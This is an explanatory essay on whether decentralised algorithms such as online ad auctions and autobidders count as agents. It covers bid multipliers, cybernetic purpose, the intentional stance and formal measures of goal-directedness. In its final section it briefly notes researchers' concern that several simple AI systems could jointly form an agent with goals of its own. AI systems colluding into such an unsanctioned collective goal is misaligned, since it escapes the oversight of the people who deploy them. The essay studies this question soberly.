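# Whether decentralised algorithms such as ad auctions can be agents without a central controller

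## How an online ad auction works

An online ad auction is an automated sale of an impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person in one place on a page. The company that runs the auction, called the operator, sets the rules and holds a separate auction for each impression while the page is loading. Advertisers set their budgets and targets beforehand, and software places the bids. The bids and the rules then determine who wins each impression, without a person choosing the winner.

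This makes ad auctions a useful test case for whether a system can be an agent without a central controller, meaning a single part or party that chooses the actions of the whole system. An agent is a system that chooses among actions in a way that serves a goal, though philosophers dispute what more it takes. A person is an agent on every account. A company plausibly is one too, but it has managers who can choose on its behalf. An ad auction has no central controller. It is a decentralised algorithm, a procedure whose result comes from many parts acting on local information. Whether such a system can have goals of its own, beyond those of the advertisers who use it, depends partly on definitions and partly on what its parts do.

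### From page load to displayed ad

Suppose a man opens a news article on his phone, and the article has room for a banner ad. The site sends an ad request to an exchange, a service that runs one auction per impression (a single showing of an ad). The exchange sends a bid request to bidders, firms whose servers buy impressions for many advertisers at once.

Most of the industry writes these messages in a shared format. IAB Tech Lab's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016, since replaced by a later version) lists what a request can include: an identifier for the auction, the type and size of the ad space, the site or app, the device, its location, and any data the seller has about the user. Google runs one of the large exchanges, and its *Introduction to real-time bidding (RTB)* similarly lists the page's address, the user's IP address, and an encrypted cookie ID, which lets a bidder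 recognise a browser it has encountered before.

Not every bidder receives every request. Buyers can filter requests by region, language or time of day, and can cap the number they receive per second. Publishers can specify in a request which advertisers and product categories they will not accept, or limit bidding to a short list of buyers.

The bidder's server then takes a few dozen milliseconds to respond. According to the trade news site PPC Land, it reads the request, applies the advertisers' targeting rules and their limits on how often one person may see the same ad, scores the opportunity, picks an ad and then sends back a bid. The server acts for many clients and, as Google explains to prospective buyers, must also choose which of them to enter in the auction, so some advertisers drop out before it begins. The server can also decline to bid.

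The exchange sets a deadline for bids in its request. Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds, depending on the ad format and the type of auction, and ignores late responses. The exchange then compares the bids, and in the ordinary case that Google's *Real-time Bidding* describes for developers, the highest one wins. The winner gets a notice that can include the price, and losers can get one with a code for why they lost. There is a separate billing notice because some exchanges charge only once the ad has appeared on the screen. Finally, the phone fetches the winning ad and displays it, less than a second after the process began.

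The exchange does not always choose the winning bid, however. In header bidding, the site collects offers from several sources and settles the sale itself. IAB Tech Lab's format has a field for recording whether the exchange or some party upstream makes the final decision. Even the comparison of bids, which looks like the one central step, may therefore happen in stages at different firms.

### What an impression is worth

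Each bid is based on an estimate of what an impression (one showing of the ad) is worth to the advertiser. Advertisers mostly care about what an impression may lead to, such as a click or, better, a conversion (a purchase, a sign-up, or whatever else the advertiser counts as success). The bidder's software therefore multiplies the value of a conversion by the predicted chance of a click and the predicted chance that a click leads to a conversion. Suppose a shoe shop earns $40 from a sale, and a statistical model predicts a 1 in 100 chance that the viewer clicks and a 1 in 20 chance that a click leads to a sale. The impression is then worth $40 × 0.01 × 0.05, or two cents.

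*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by a large group of Google researchers, says that machine-learning models make these predictions, which vary from auction to auction depending on the information in each request. The same impression can therefore be worth different amounts to the shoe shop and to a bank, and two bidders with different models could estimate its value to the same shop differently.

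Researchers disagree about how accurate these numbers are. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* (2023) assumes that the platform can calculate the exact monetary value of an impression to an advertiser, since it sees all the data. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) says that a precise value is often impossible to assign and that advertisers use crude proxies instead. The second view seems much more accurate, because a platform can count the sales that follow a click but cannot directly see which of them would have happened anyway. Any goal the bidding software pursues is therefore a measurable proxy for what the advertiser wants.

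### Who pays what

The highest bidder wins and pays either their own bid, in a first-price auction, or the next highest bid, in a second-price auction.

The pricing rule affects how a buyer should bid. Suppose a buyer values an impression at 10 and wants to maximise profit. Under the second-price rule, bidding 10 is safe whatever the others bid. If the highest rival bid is 6, any bid above 6 wins at a price of 6, so bidding less than 10 gains nothing and risks losing. If the highest rival bid is 12, the buyer can win only by paying 12 for something worth 10. The buyer's bid determines whether they win but doesn't affect the price they pay. Economists call an auction with this property truthful. Under the first-price rule, a winning bid of 10 leaves no profit, so a sensible buyer bids less, by an amount that depends on what they guess the others will bid.

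In 2016, second-price auctions were still the default in IAB Tech Lab's format. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, Google switched its ad exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, and Twitter did the same for mobile apps in 2020. Much of the theory still concerns second-price auctions, because they are truthful and therefore far easier to analyse, and the worked example below also uses one. Real sales have complications that change the arithmetic but not the principle. For example, a search page may have several slots, with the lower ones worth less because fewer people look at them.

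### Why advertisers hand the bidding to software

Advertisers once set bids by hand, for instance one bid for each group of search keywords. Most now use an autobidder, software that takes an advertiser's budget or return target and calculates a separate bid for every impression to meet it.

The products differ in what the advertiser enters. The oldest kind takes a daily budget and tries to get as many clicks as it will buy. A later kind takes a target cost per conversion. Another takes a target return on spend, which is the least value the advertiser wants for each unit of money spent. This covers the cost-per-conversion case as well, because an advertiser willing to pay at most $2 per conversion wants at least half a conversion per dollar.

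More than 80% of Google advertisers use automated bidding, according to Google's *Deliver better results with automated bidding*. That figure comes from an undated sales page (online in April 2025), and it counts advertisers rather than their spending, so the share of impressions that autobidders buy could be much higher or lower. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) calls automated bidding the default in markets of this type, and Anagnostides and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it increasingly dominates them. PPC Land's *Google Ads marks 25 years with shift from manual campaigns* reports that Google's set-up screens now put Performance Max first, a campaign format that automates the choice of audience and placement as well as the bids. Most of these writers work for Google or with it, but there is little reason to doubt them when they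 describe automation as the normal case.

Speed and volume account for some of the appeal of automated bidding, since no human can price an impression in a tenth of a second. The popularity of return targets is more puzzling, because economists would expect a firm to maximise profit (value minus cost) instead. Paes Leme and colleagues admit that there is no consensus on the reason. One possible reason they suggest is that advertisers can check whether a return target was met from what they spent and what they got, whereas checking that software had maximised profit would require knowing every price at which it might have bought. They add that companies already judge marketing departments by such ratios, and that ratios let an advertiser compare the internet with television or print. Return targets also suit advertisers because they look at totals over many auctions and care little about any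 single one. *Truthful Auctions for Automated Bidding in Online Advertising* builds its whole model on this feature.

### The rule an autobidder follows

An autobidder has three jobs: predict the value of each impression, forecast supply and prices, and set bids so as to hit the target. The third is surprisingly simple. The usual method scales every value by the same number:

bid = multiplier × value

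This number is the bid multiplier. With a multiplier of 1, the autobidder bids what each impression is worth. With 1.2 it bids a fifth more, and with 0.5 it bids half.

One multiplier can be enough for millions of different impressions because, in a second-price auction, it selects them by their ratio of value to price. The price is the best rival bid, so a bid of multiplier × value wins whenever value divided by price exceeds some cut-off. Raising the multiplier lowers the cut-off, so the autobidder wins the best bargains first and then slightly worse ones, which is the order in which a buyer who knew all the prices would choose them. Aggarwal and colleagues prove a version of this. If the auction is truthful and the multiplier has the right value, the bids win the same set of impressions as the best plan made with all the prices known in advance.

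Finding the right value is a matter of trial and correction. Paes Leme and colleagues give the rule for a return target:

- when the value won so far more than satisfies the target, there is slack, so raise the multiplier;
- when the value won falls short of the target, lower it.

The multiplier changes at a rate equal to (value won ÷ target) − money spent, so it rises when there is slack and falls when there is a shortfall. This is a form of feedback control, in which a system measures the gap between a result and its target and acts to shrink it. Paes Leme and colleagues compare it to the controllers that regulate temperature in heating and air-conditioning systems.

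Budgets work in much the same way, under the name of pacing, which means adjusting the bid multiplier so that spending stays within the budget. Take a method that Aggarwal and colleagues credit to Balseiro and Gur, for an advertiser who wants profit but has limited funds. The bid is value ÷ (1 + *a*), where *a* starts at zero. After every auction the software compares the price it has just paid with an even share of the budget. If it paid more, *a* goes up and later bids shrink; if it paid less, *a* comes down, though never below zero. (The survey prints this subtraction the other way round, which would raise bids after overspending; the text beside it makes the intended direction plain.)

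With a budget of 1,000 for 10,000 auctions, the even share is 0.10 per auction. Each win at a price of 0.50 spends 0.40 more than that share, and each loss spends 0.10 less. So *a* holds steady when the bidder wins one auction in five, and at that rate it spends exactly its budget. The method makes no forecasts, but if values and prices come from a stable random source, its shortfall against a bidder with perfect foresight grows at most with the square root of the number of auctions. A hundred times as many auctions therefore raise the bound on the shortfall only tenfold.

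An advertiser can have a return target and a budget together, and a single multiplier still does the job. For a buyer who wants as much value as possible, and at least one unit of it per unit spent, the formula in the survey comes to

multiplier = (1 + *r*) ÷ (*r* + *b*)

where *r* measures how much extra value the advertiser would gain from a slightly looser return target, and *b* how much from a slightly larger budget. A limit that does not pinch counts as zero. If *r* is 2 and the budget is ample, the multiplier is 1.5. If the budget pinches as well and *b* is also 2, it drops to 0.75.

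### Three impressions

A small example, similar to those Paes Leme and colleagues use, illustrates the return rule. Three impressions are for sale by second-price auction, and the advertiser wants at least one unit of value for each unit of money spent.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the advertiser | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Highest rival bid | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Value per unit of price | 1.67 | 1.14 | 0.67 |
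| Multiplier must exceed | 0.6 | 0.875 | 1.5 |

Suppose the autobidder starts with a multiplier of 1 and bids the true values of 10, 8 and 6. It wins the first two impressions and pays 6 and 7, getting a value of 18 for a cost of 13. The return is about 1.38 per unit of cost, which is well above the target. This leaves slack of 5, so the autobidder raises the multiplier. The results stay the same until the multiplier passes 1.5, when the bids are a little over 15, 12 and 9. The advertiser then wins all three impressions, for a value of 24 and a cost of 22. The return drops to about 1.09, which still meets the target.

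On the third impression, the advertiser pays 9 for something worth 6. A buyer seeking profit would have stopped after two impressions with a surplus of 5, whereas this one ends with 2. The autobidder is still following its instructions to get as much value as possible while keeping the total return above the line, because the surplus from the first two impressions covers the loss on the third. Some slack remains, so the multiplier would keep rising if a fourth impression were available on even worse terms.

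If the target rises to 1.2 and the same three impressions are sold every round, with the rivals' bids fixed, the multiplier never settles, because two wins beat the target and three wins miss it. Below 1.5, the bidder wins two impressions worth 18 at a cost of 13, which is 2 less than the target allows (18 ÷ 1.2 = 15), so the multiplier rises. Above 1.5, the bidder wins all three, worth 24, at a cost of 22, which is 2 more than the target allows (24 ÷ 1.2 = 20), so the multiplier falls. It hovers around 1.5 and spends half its time on either side. The average value per round is then 21 and the average cost 17.5, which meets the target of 1.2 exactly, although no single round does. Paes Leme and colleagues show that this holds generally for their rule. Provided the multiplier stays within bounds, the average shortfall shrinks towards zero in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. With thousands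 of small impressions instead of three large ones, the jumps between rounds are also smaller.

The result in this example depends on the payment rule. In a first-price auction, the advertiser pays its own bid, multiplier × value, for each win, so its return is always one divided by the multiplier, whatever its rivals bid. A target of 1 would hold the multiplier at 1, and the advertiser would pay 18 for two impressions worth 18. To get all three for about 22, it would have to bid just over 6, 7 and 9, and no single multiplier produces those bids. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the best bid in a first-price auction is no longer a fixed multiple of value, and that the software also has to learn something about the competing bids.

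### What is local and what is common

Each step uses very little information. In the second-price case, an autobidder needs only the total value it has won, the total money it has spent and its advertiser's target to update its multiplier. It does not need to know any other advertiser's values, budget, target or multiplier. Other bidders affect it only through the auctions it loses and the prices it pays. Advertisers choosing targets, publishers setting filters and bidders choosing which client to enter also rely on local information.

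Everyone in a given auction has the same message format, deadline, method of comparing bids and breaking ties, and rule for who pays what. The exchange applies these mechanically to the bids it receives and needs no information about why a bid is high. The operator wrote the rules and can change them, as Google did in 2019.

Local and common are harder to separate in practice than in the models. An autobidder may belong to an independent firm or to the platform that runs the auction, and in the second case one company's servers calculate the bids of competing advertisers. The models that predict clicks and sales can also learn from many advertisers' data at once. "Local" therefore refers to the inputs to each bidding calculation, not to who owns the computers. A platform could pool all its data and choose all the bids jointly, but in the standard set-up each advertiser's multiplier responds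 to that advertiser's own results.

Each autobidder is goal-directed in a modest and fairly uncontroversial sense, because it tends towards a certain result and adjusts to reach that result again when prices change. The example held the rival bids of 6, 7 and 9 fixed, but in a real market such bids would mostly come from other autobidders that are also adjusting, and who sees which ad depends on all the multipliers together. No advertiser set a target for that overall pattern, and none of the rules above contains one, which leaves the question of whether the system as a whole has a target.

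## The view that the auction system is itself an agent

One way to look for a goal in the whole system is to ignore what anyone intended and see what the system reliably brings about. Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman (2021) take this approach in *The social turn of artificial intelligence*, where they argue that some online platforms, counted together with their users, are agents whose goals the users may not share. They do not discuss ad auctions, but eBay is one of their examples, and their definitions fit an ad auction quite well.

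### The definitions

Cristianini and colleagues start from a very broad idea of an agent as any system that can choose among several actions and whose choice affects something in its environment. Organisms, artefacts and organisations all qualify.

An agent is autonomous if its internal states and processes determine its choices in a way that depends on its past interactions with the environment. It is heteronomous if an outside controller picks its actions. Whether a system counts as autonomous can depend on where one draws its boundary. Cristianini, Ladyman and Scantamburlo, in *Social Machinery and Intelligence*, a longer draft of the paper, give the example of an excavator, which is heteronomous by itself but autonomous if one counts the driver as part of it.

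An autonomous agent is goal-driven if one can model it as choosing actions by their expected utility, meaning the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. Its behaviour only has to do better than random, on average, at achieving some outcome, which then counts as its goal.

A social machine is a machine in which some of the parts are people, called participants. The participants deal with one another through a standard interface, such as a ballot paper, an order form or a web page, which also limits what they can do. Assembly lines, voting schemes and auctions are social machines in this sense. The term dates from a 1999 book by Tim Berners-Lee and Mark Fischetti, and *On social machines for algorithmic regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) uses it to discuss proposals for regulating society by algorithm.

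The micro level is the behaviour of the participants, and the macro level is the behaviour of the whole machine. Autonomous agents can exist at either level, at both or at neither. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where customers pay crowds of workers to do small tasks, the customer specifies each task, so the machine as a whole is heteronomous, meaning controlled from outside. A video recommender is autonomous because it picks its own actions.

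An ad auction also seems to be autonomous on these definitions. Its action is to show one ad rather than another, which affects what the man reading the news article sees. Its internal states include the bid multipliers and the remaining budgets, which depend on earlier auctions, and nobody outside the auction picks the winner. To count as goal-driven, it needs only some outcome that it achieves more often than would happen by chance.

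### Labels, videos and sales

The paper's clearest example of a goal that no participant has is the ESP game, an online guessing game from 2003. The game showed the same picture to two strangers who could not communicate, and gave them points when both typed the same word. Since the picture was all they had in common, the best way to score was to type a word that described it. The players got some entertainment, and their answers gave the designers image labels that software could not reliably produce at the time. Once a pair had agreed on a word for an image, the game banned that word for later pairs, so each image collected several labels.

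Von Ahn and Dabbish, who designed the game, report in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* that 13,630 people played in the first four months and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. They asked 15 volunteers to rate the labels on 20 images. On average, the volunteers said they would use 85% of the labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and thought under 2% had nothing to do with the picture.

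Cristianini and colleagues cite a much larger figure, writing that experiments showed 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month. Nobody ran such an experiment. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated the figure from the average rate of 3.89 labels per minute for each pair, assuming that 5,000 people would play 24 hours a day for 31 days and give each image a single label. The measured figures are enough for the argument, which requires only that labels accumulate while the players pursue something else. Cristianini and colleagues compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and regard the drift towards better-labelled images as the system's goal.

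A video recommender such as YouTube's records which videos a person watches, for how long, and which suggestions they ignore. It uses this record to choose what to offer that person next and to learn what to offer others. Users want to be entertained or informed, while the system steers towards more clicks and more time spent watching. On this view, the intelligence lies in the interaction between the software and the users, with "no homunculus in charge", meaning no little person inside running the system.

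eBay is the example closest to an ad auction. Each buyer would like to hide the most they would pay and get the item cheaply, yet the system tends to find the buyer who would pay most. Suppose three people want a camera, and would pay up to 100, 80 and 50 for it. If the sale follows the second-price rule, each can safely bid their full amount, so the first buyer wins and pays 80. Picking a buyer at random would find the right person only one time in three. None of the buyers is trying to discover who values the camera most, and the seller doesn't need to know any of the three amounts beforehand.

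The rules produce this result by design. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, studies how to write rules under which self-interested participants bring about a chosen result. Cristianini and colleagues describe eBay's auctions as one of the few social machines whose goal people know how to program.

Ad auctions with autobidders achieve this kind of result less reliably. In the earlier example with three impressions, an autobidder raised its multiplier until it won an impression worth 6 to its advertiser against a rival bid of 9. If the rival had bid its true value, the impression went to the buyer who valued it less. But each autobidder still bids more for what its advertiser values more, so the auction probably matches impressions to the advertisers who value them better than a random draw would, which is enough to meet the paper's definition.

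The examples differ, though, in how much they rely on a central component. In the ESP game, a central server paired the players, handed out the pictures and compared the words. YouTube's recommendation software picks which videos to offer, which comes close to choosing the actions of the whole system. The software depends on the behaviour of millions of users, but a human manager who depends on other people's reports is still in charge. eBay is a better example of goal-like behaviour without a central controller, because its software mostly applies a fixed rule to the bids it receives.

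### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The idea that a machine can have a purpose of its own comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. One of its founding texts is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

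Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. They argue that some machines are not purposeful in this sense. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not move towards a final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but it works just as well when fired at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful because signals from the target keep changing its course. This is negative feedback, which an autobidder also uses to adjust its multiplier.

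Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, put the idea into the slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does, which Cristianini and colleagues take from his *What is cybernetics?* (2002). He meant that an observer should infer a system's purpose from its behaviour and ignore what its managers claim for it. In *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979), for example, he concluded that the purpose of the railway network was to discourage him from travelling by rail. His reason, given in *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985), was that there is no point in attributing to a system a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve.

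Cristianini and colleagues follow Beer in defining an autonomous agent's goal as the net effect of its choices. This makes it easy to attribute goals to a system with no central controller, because there is no need to find a person who holds the goal or a component that stores it. However, Beer's principle is looser than the 1943 account by Rosenblueth and colleagues, who considered not only results but also whether signals from the goal guide the behaviour.

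### Whether such a system can fail

Taken literally, Beer's principle means a system can never fail to achieve its goal, because its goal is whatever net effect its choices turn out to have. Calling that effect a goal then adds nothing to a description of the results. The principle also gives systems too many goals, since under it side effects count as goals too. Ad exchanges reliably heat the buildings that house their servers, but it would be strange to call this their purpose.

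Cristianini and colleagues can partly reply by pointing to the phrase "on average" in the definition of a goal-driven agent. If a system's goal is what it achieves more often than chance would, it can still miss that goal on a particular occasion. Suppose the bidder who would pay most for an impression bids after the exchange's deadline. The exchange ignores that bid and sells to someone else, so the auction fails by the standard of its usual results. In the draft, they add that an agent acting on false beliefs can be rational even though its actions fail to maximise its expected utility.

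This reply allows only for occasional failure. A woman can try repeatedly over thirty years to give up smoking and fail every time, and people would still say that she was trying to give up. Under Beer's principle, a system cannot have a purpose that it always fails to achieve.

A better reply comes from the 1943 account, in which Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light but turns too sharply. It overshoots, corrects, overshoots further the other way, and ends up missing the light. The light is still its goal, because the light's direction and brightness steer it throughout. On this account, an observer can work out a system's goal from the errors it responds to, and then check separately whether it reaches that goal. This also rules out warm buildings as a goal of an ad exchange, since the exchange does not sell more ads when the server room is cold.

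To adopt this reply, Cristianini and his co-authors would have to stop defining a system's goal by what the system does and treat its behaviour as evidence of the goal instead. Cristianini may have moved in that direction. The University of Bath, announcing a lecture based on his later book *The Shortcut*, describes intelligent agents as capable of pursuing their goals "in new situations". The only way to find out whether a system does this is to change its circumstances and watch how it responds.

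The ESP game is a good test of the two accounts, because its labels turned out to be less useful than they looked. *Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) describes a program that played without looking at the picture. It guessed from the banned words, or tried common words if there were none. It agreed with its human partner on 69% of all images, and on 81% of those with at least one banned word, because the game rewards obvious answers. A player who recognises an oak does better to type "tree" or "green", because a stranger is more likely to type the same.

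One could describe the game as failing to produce informative labels or as succeeding at producing obvious ones. Beer's principle implies the second description because obvious labels are what came out. The 1943 account also supports it, and gives a more informative reason, based on what the game responded to. The original game responded to disagreement by keeping a pair on the same picture until they agreed or both passed, and to repetition by banning used words. It had no measure of how much a new word added. On this account, the people who wanted informative labels failed, rather than the game, because they had built a system that steered towards something else.

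### Thermostats and rivers

Doing better than random is a weak requirement, and a thermostat easily meets it. Cristianini and colleagues accept this. Their draft gives the thermostat as a classic example of an autonomous agent, since it has two possible actions and chooses between them according to the temperature. The draft also lists automatic doors, cells and plants. The published paper omits the thermostat example, but a thermostat still qualifies as an agent under its definitions.

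This view is consistent, but it counts very simple systems as agents. If an ad auction is an agent only in the sense that a thermostat is, the claim is much less surprising than it sounds, and philosophers with stricter definitions will say it misses what matters about agency.

Rivers are more of a problem, because hardly anyone wants to count them as agents. Water in a river reaches the sea far more reliably than water moving at random would, and if a landslide blocks the river, the water rises until it flows around. The obvious reply is that a river doesn't choose anything, but the paper says little about what choosing is, and a thermostat's "choice" is also just a physical process.

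Rosenblueth and colleagues exclude passive behaviour, in which the object is not the source of the energy. This would rule out a river, which gravity pulls along. It also rules out a soaring bird, their own example of passive behaviour, even though the bird may well be heading somewhere.

A better reply uses what Cristianini and colleagues say about sensing. An agent senses its environment if it has an internal signal that varies with something outside and it uses that signal to make its choice. A thermostat has such a signal, which can be fooled. A candle held near the sensor will keep the heating off while the room goes cold. A river can't be fooled in this way because the slope moves the water directly, without any internal signal. Cristianini and colleagues say only that agents "typically" need information about their environment, so they should make this a requirement if they want to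 exclude rivers.

An ad auction passes the sensing test. Bids signal what impressions are worth, and an inaccurate bid can cause the auction to misallocate them. If a faulty model overestimates how many people will click on a bank's ad, the bank bids too much and wins impressions that other advertisers value more.

Feedback is harder to find at the level of the whole auction. The exchange compares the bids once and awards the impression, without checking afterwards whether the winner valued it most. The autobidders correct their errors, but each corrects for its own advertiser's budget or return. The case for attributing a goal to a recommender is stronger here, since it measures how long people watch and changes its suggestions accordingly. The 1943 account does allow for purposeful behaviour with no correction on the way, such as a frog striking at a fly too quickly to adjust its aim, and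 a single auction is closer to this than to the torpedo.

### Goals that others set

The published paper contains an apparent contradiction. Cristianini and colleagues say that a recommender pursues an "externally set goal", perhaps more traffic and advertising revenue. But they conclude that such systems pursue goals "not necessarily set by their designers", which emerge from the whole system and may drift as new users join.

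The paper defines autonomy by who picks the actions, regardless of who picked the goal. It gives the example of American eels, which all migrate to the Sargasso Sea, though each eel responds to its own situation on the way. Similarly, a company can set a recommender's goal without choosing any of the videos it recommends. This seems right, and it holds for people too. A saleswoman whose boss sets her quota is still an agent when she decides which customers to call.

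That explains how a system with an external goal can be autonomous, but not how the same goal can be both set by the designers and unintended by them. The draft is more helpful here, because Cristianini and colleagues separate the goals of the users, the system and the designers. Users of a video service might want entertainment, the system maximises clicks, and the designers might want to find relevant and beneficial content. The designers choose clicks because they have to give the system something it can measure, and the system then raises clicks with whatever works, including junk that satisfies neither users nor designers. The goal is externally set because the designers chose the measure, and it is unintended because they wanted something else.

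The paper still uses "goal" loosely, for both the measure a company gives its software to optimise and the net effect of the whole system, users included. These could differ, because software built to increase clicks might annoy people so much that they leave, and the net effect would be fewer clicks.

Even an operator who notices the gap may struggle to close it. Google bought a licence for the ESP game in 2006, as EduTech Wiki's *ESP game* (2013) records, and ran its own version until 2011. To encourage more specific labels, it awarded between 50 and 150 points depending on the word. Robertson and colleagues judged the differences in points too small. When their program played for points instead of matches, it made the same first guess 95% of the time.

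The distinction between a chosen measure and a net effect makes it harder to argue that ad auctions are agents, because nobody has given the basic auction a measure that the whole system is supposed to raise. Any goal of the whole system would have to be emergent or built into the rules, as eBay's is.

In the draft, Cristianini and colleagues suggest that if designers use mechanism design, the goal of the system is its Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can gain by changing their behaviour alone. No participant or planner needs to know what this state is. But equilibria are common, and being one is not enough to make a state a goal. Two petrol stations on the same road may cut prices until neither makes much money and neither can gain by raising its price alone. It would be odd to call these low profits the goal of the system the two stations form. For an equilibrium to be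 a goal, something would also have to push the system back towards it after a disturbance. Whether autobidders do that depends on how they respond to one another over time.

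## The view that a group is an agent when treating it as one predicts its behaviour

Cristianini and colleagues infer a system's goal from its results. The philosopher Daniel Dennett instead asked whether assuming a goal helps an observer predict what the system will do next. He called predicting behaviour this way the intentional stance. On this view, a group is an agent if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a single rational chooser, whether or not anyone is in charge.

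### The intentional stance

People constantly take the intentional stance towards each other. If someone throws a brick at a man, anyone can predict that he will duck, because he can see the brick and doesn't want it to hit him. Dennett points out in *Real Patterns* (1991) that predicting the same movement from physics would mean tracing light from the brick to his eye and then signals through his nerves, which is hopeless in practice.

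His more elaborate example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough pattern of cells can work as a general-purpose computer, so in principle a pattern could play chess against itself. An observer could predict this pattern by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could instead work out a good move for white and predict that move. This prediction may be wrong, since the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of calculation. The cells together run a single chess program, although no cell has any information about chess or directs the others.

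The stance also works on a thermostat. We can predict what it will do by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but this gains very little because a description of the switch is just as short. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, that talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies events that otherwise have little in common. A woman who phones for a taxi, runs for a bus and asks a colleague for a lift is doing three physically different things, and "she wants to get home" connects them. A thermostat does the same thing each time for the same physical reason.

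Dennett's test does not specify how accurate the predictions must be or what they must improve on. Several groups of researchers have tried to make the test precise, mostly for single systems.

### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water well, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

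Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips to the opposite side 75% of the time, the cheese is still probably on the right, but a mouse that wants it should now set off to the left. If the mouse learns to do this, its choice depends on where it will end up rather than on a habit of heading right.

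Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general method by separating what happens on one occasion from the rules that govern it. The mouse's direction, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are variables. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines it. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks which other mechanisms change in response. The mouse's direction is a decision because its mechanism responds to the ice and the cheese, and would stop responding if the direction had no effect on anything.

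The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese at random wherever it goes, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so the mouse's position was only a means. Getting the cheese is an end, because the mouse adapts when the cheese moves, even when getting it leads to nothing else.

Kenton and colleagues define agents more strictly than Cristianini and colleagues, whose definition includes thermostats. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself under the stricter definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

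MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that nothing in this method determines what counts as a mechanism. They show that the mouse example can be written with or without separate mechanism variables, and that the method finds an agent only in the version with them. This choice also affects autobidders. If an autobidder's rule is its current bid multiplier, the rule changes whenever rival prices do, so the autobidder is an agent. If its rule is the formula that updates the multiplier, the rule never changes, and the autobidder is in the same position as the thermostat.

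### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a score that is closer to Dennett's idea. They first choose a possible goal and model how something pursuing that goal would behave. The model can have any level of competence, but is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing beyond the goal. They then measure how much better this model predicts the actual behaviour than a random guess would:

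score = average log of the probability the model gave to the action taken − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)

The measure uses whichever level of competence best predicts behaviour. If a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time, the best model also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how strongly behaviour depends on the cheese, regardless of direction.

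The score improves on a simple comparison with chance because it accounts for how hard the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a small grid with a cliff along one edge. The best possible behaviour scored 37.8 when the target was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three squares, although the score rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Many ways of moving reach an easy target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that anything was aiming for it. A system also scores zero for any goal it can't affect.

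The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses. Any fully predictable system gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to perform exactly the actions it performs, and a system may score close to zero because nobody measured what it was pursuing. Because the score covers only the conditions in which the system is running, a habit could also score as highly as a goal if the two have always led to the same behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that the experiments used by Kenton and colleagues may be better at telling them apart.

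### From several agents to one

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply this approach to groups, partly because they worry that several simple AI systems could together form an agent with its own goals. They start with a detailed model of the group's members and ask whether a simpler model, with one agent in place of several, makes the same predictions.

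The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram of which variables affect which others, where some of the variables are decisions. Each decision-maker has a utility function, which scores every possible outcome. Every variable also has a mechanism, as in the work of Kenton and colleagues, and a decision's mechanism is the decision-maker's policy.

A decision-maker responds rationally to a utility if it always has a policy that a rational chooser with that utility could have picked. Jørgensen and colleagues allow for various ideas of rationality, but mostly use best response. Write *c* for the context, meaning the mechanisms of everything else. A policy *s* is a best response to *c* if

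expected utility of *s* in *c* ≥ expected utility of *s′* in *c*, for every other available policy *s′*

A decision-maker is an agent with a given utility if its policy is a best response, judged by that utility, in every context, including contexts that never come up in practice.

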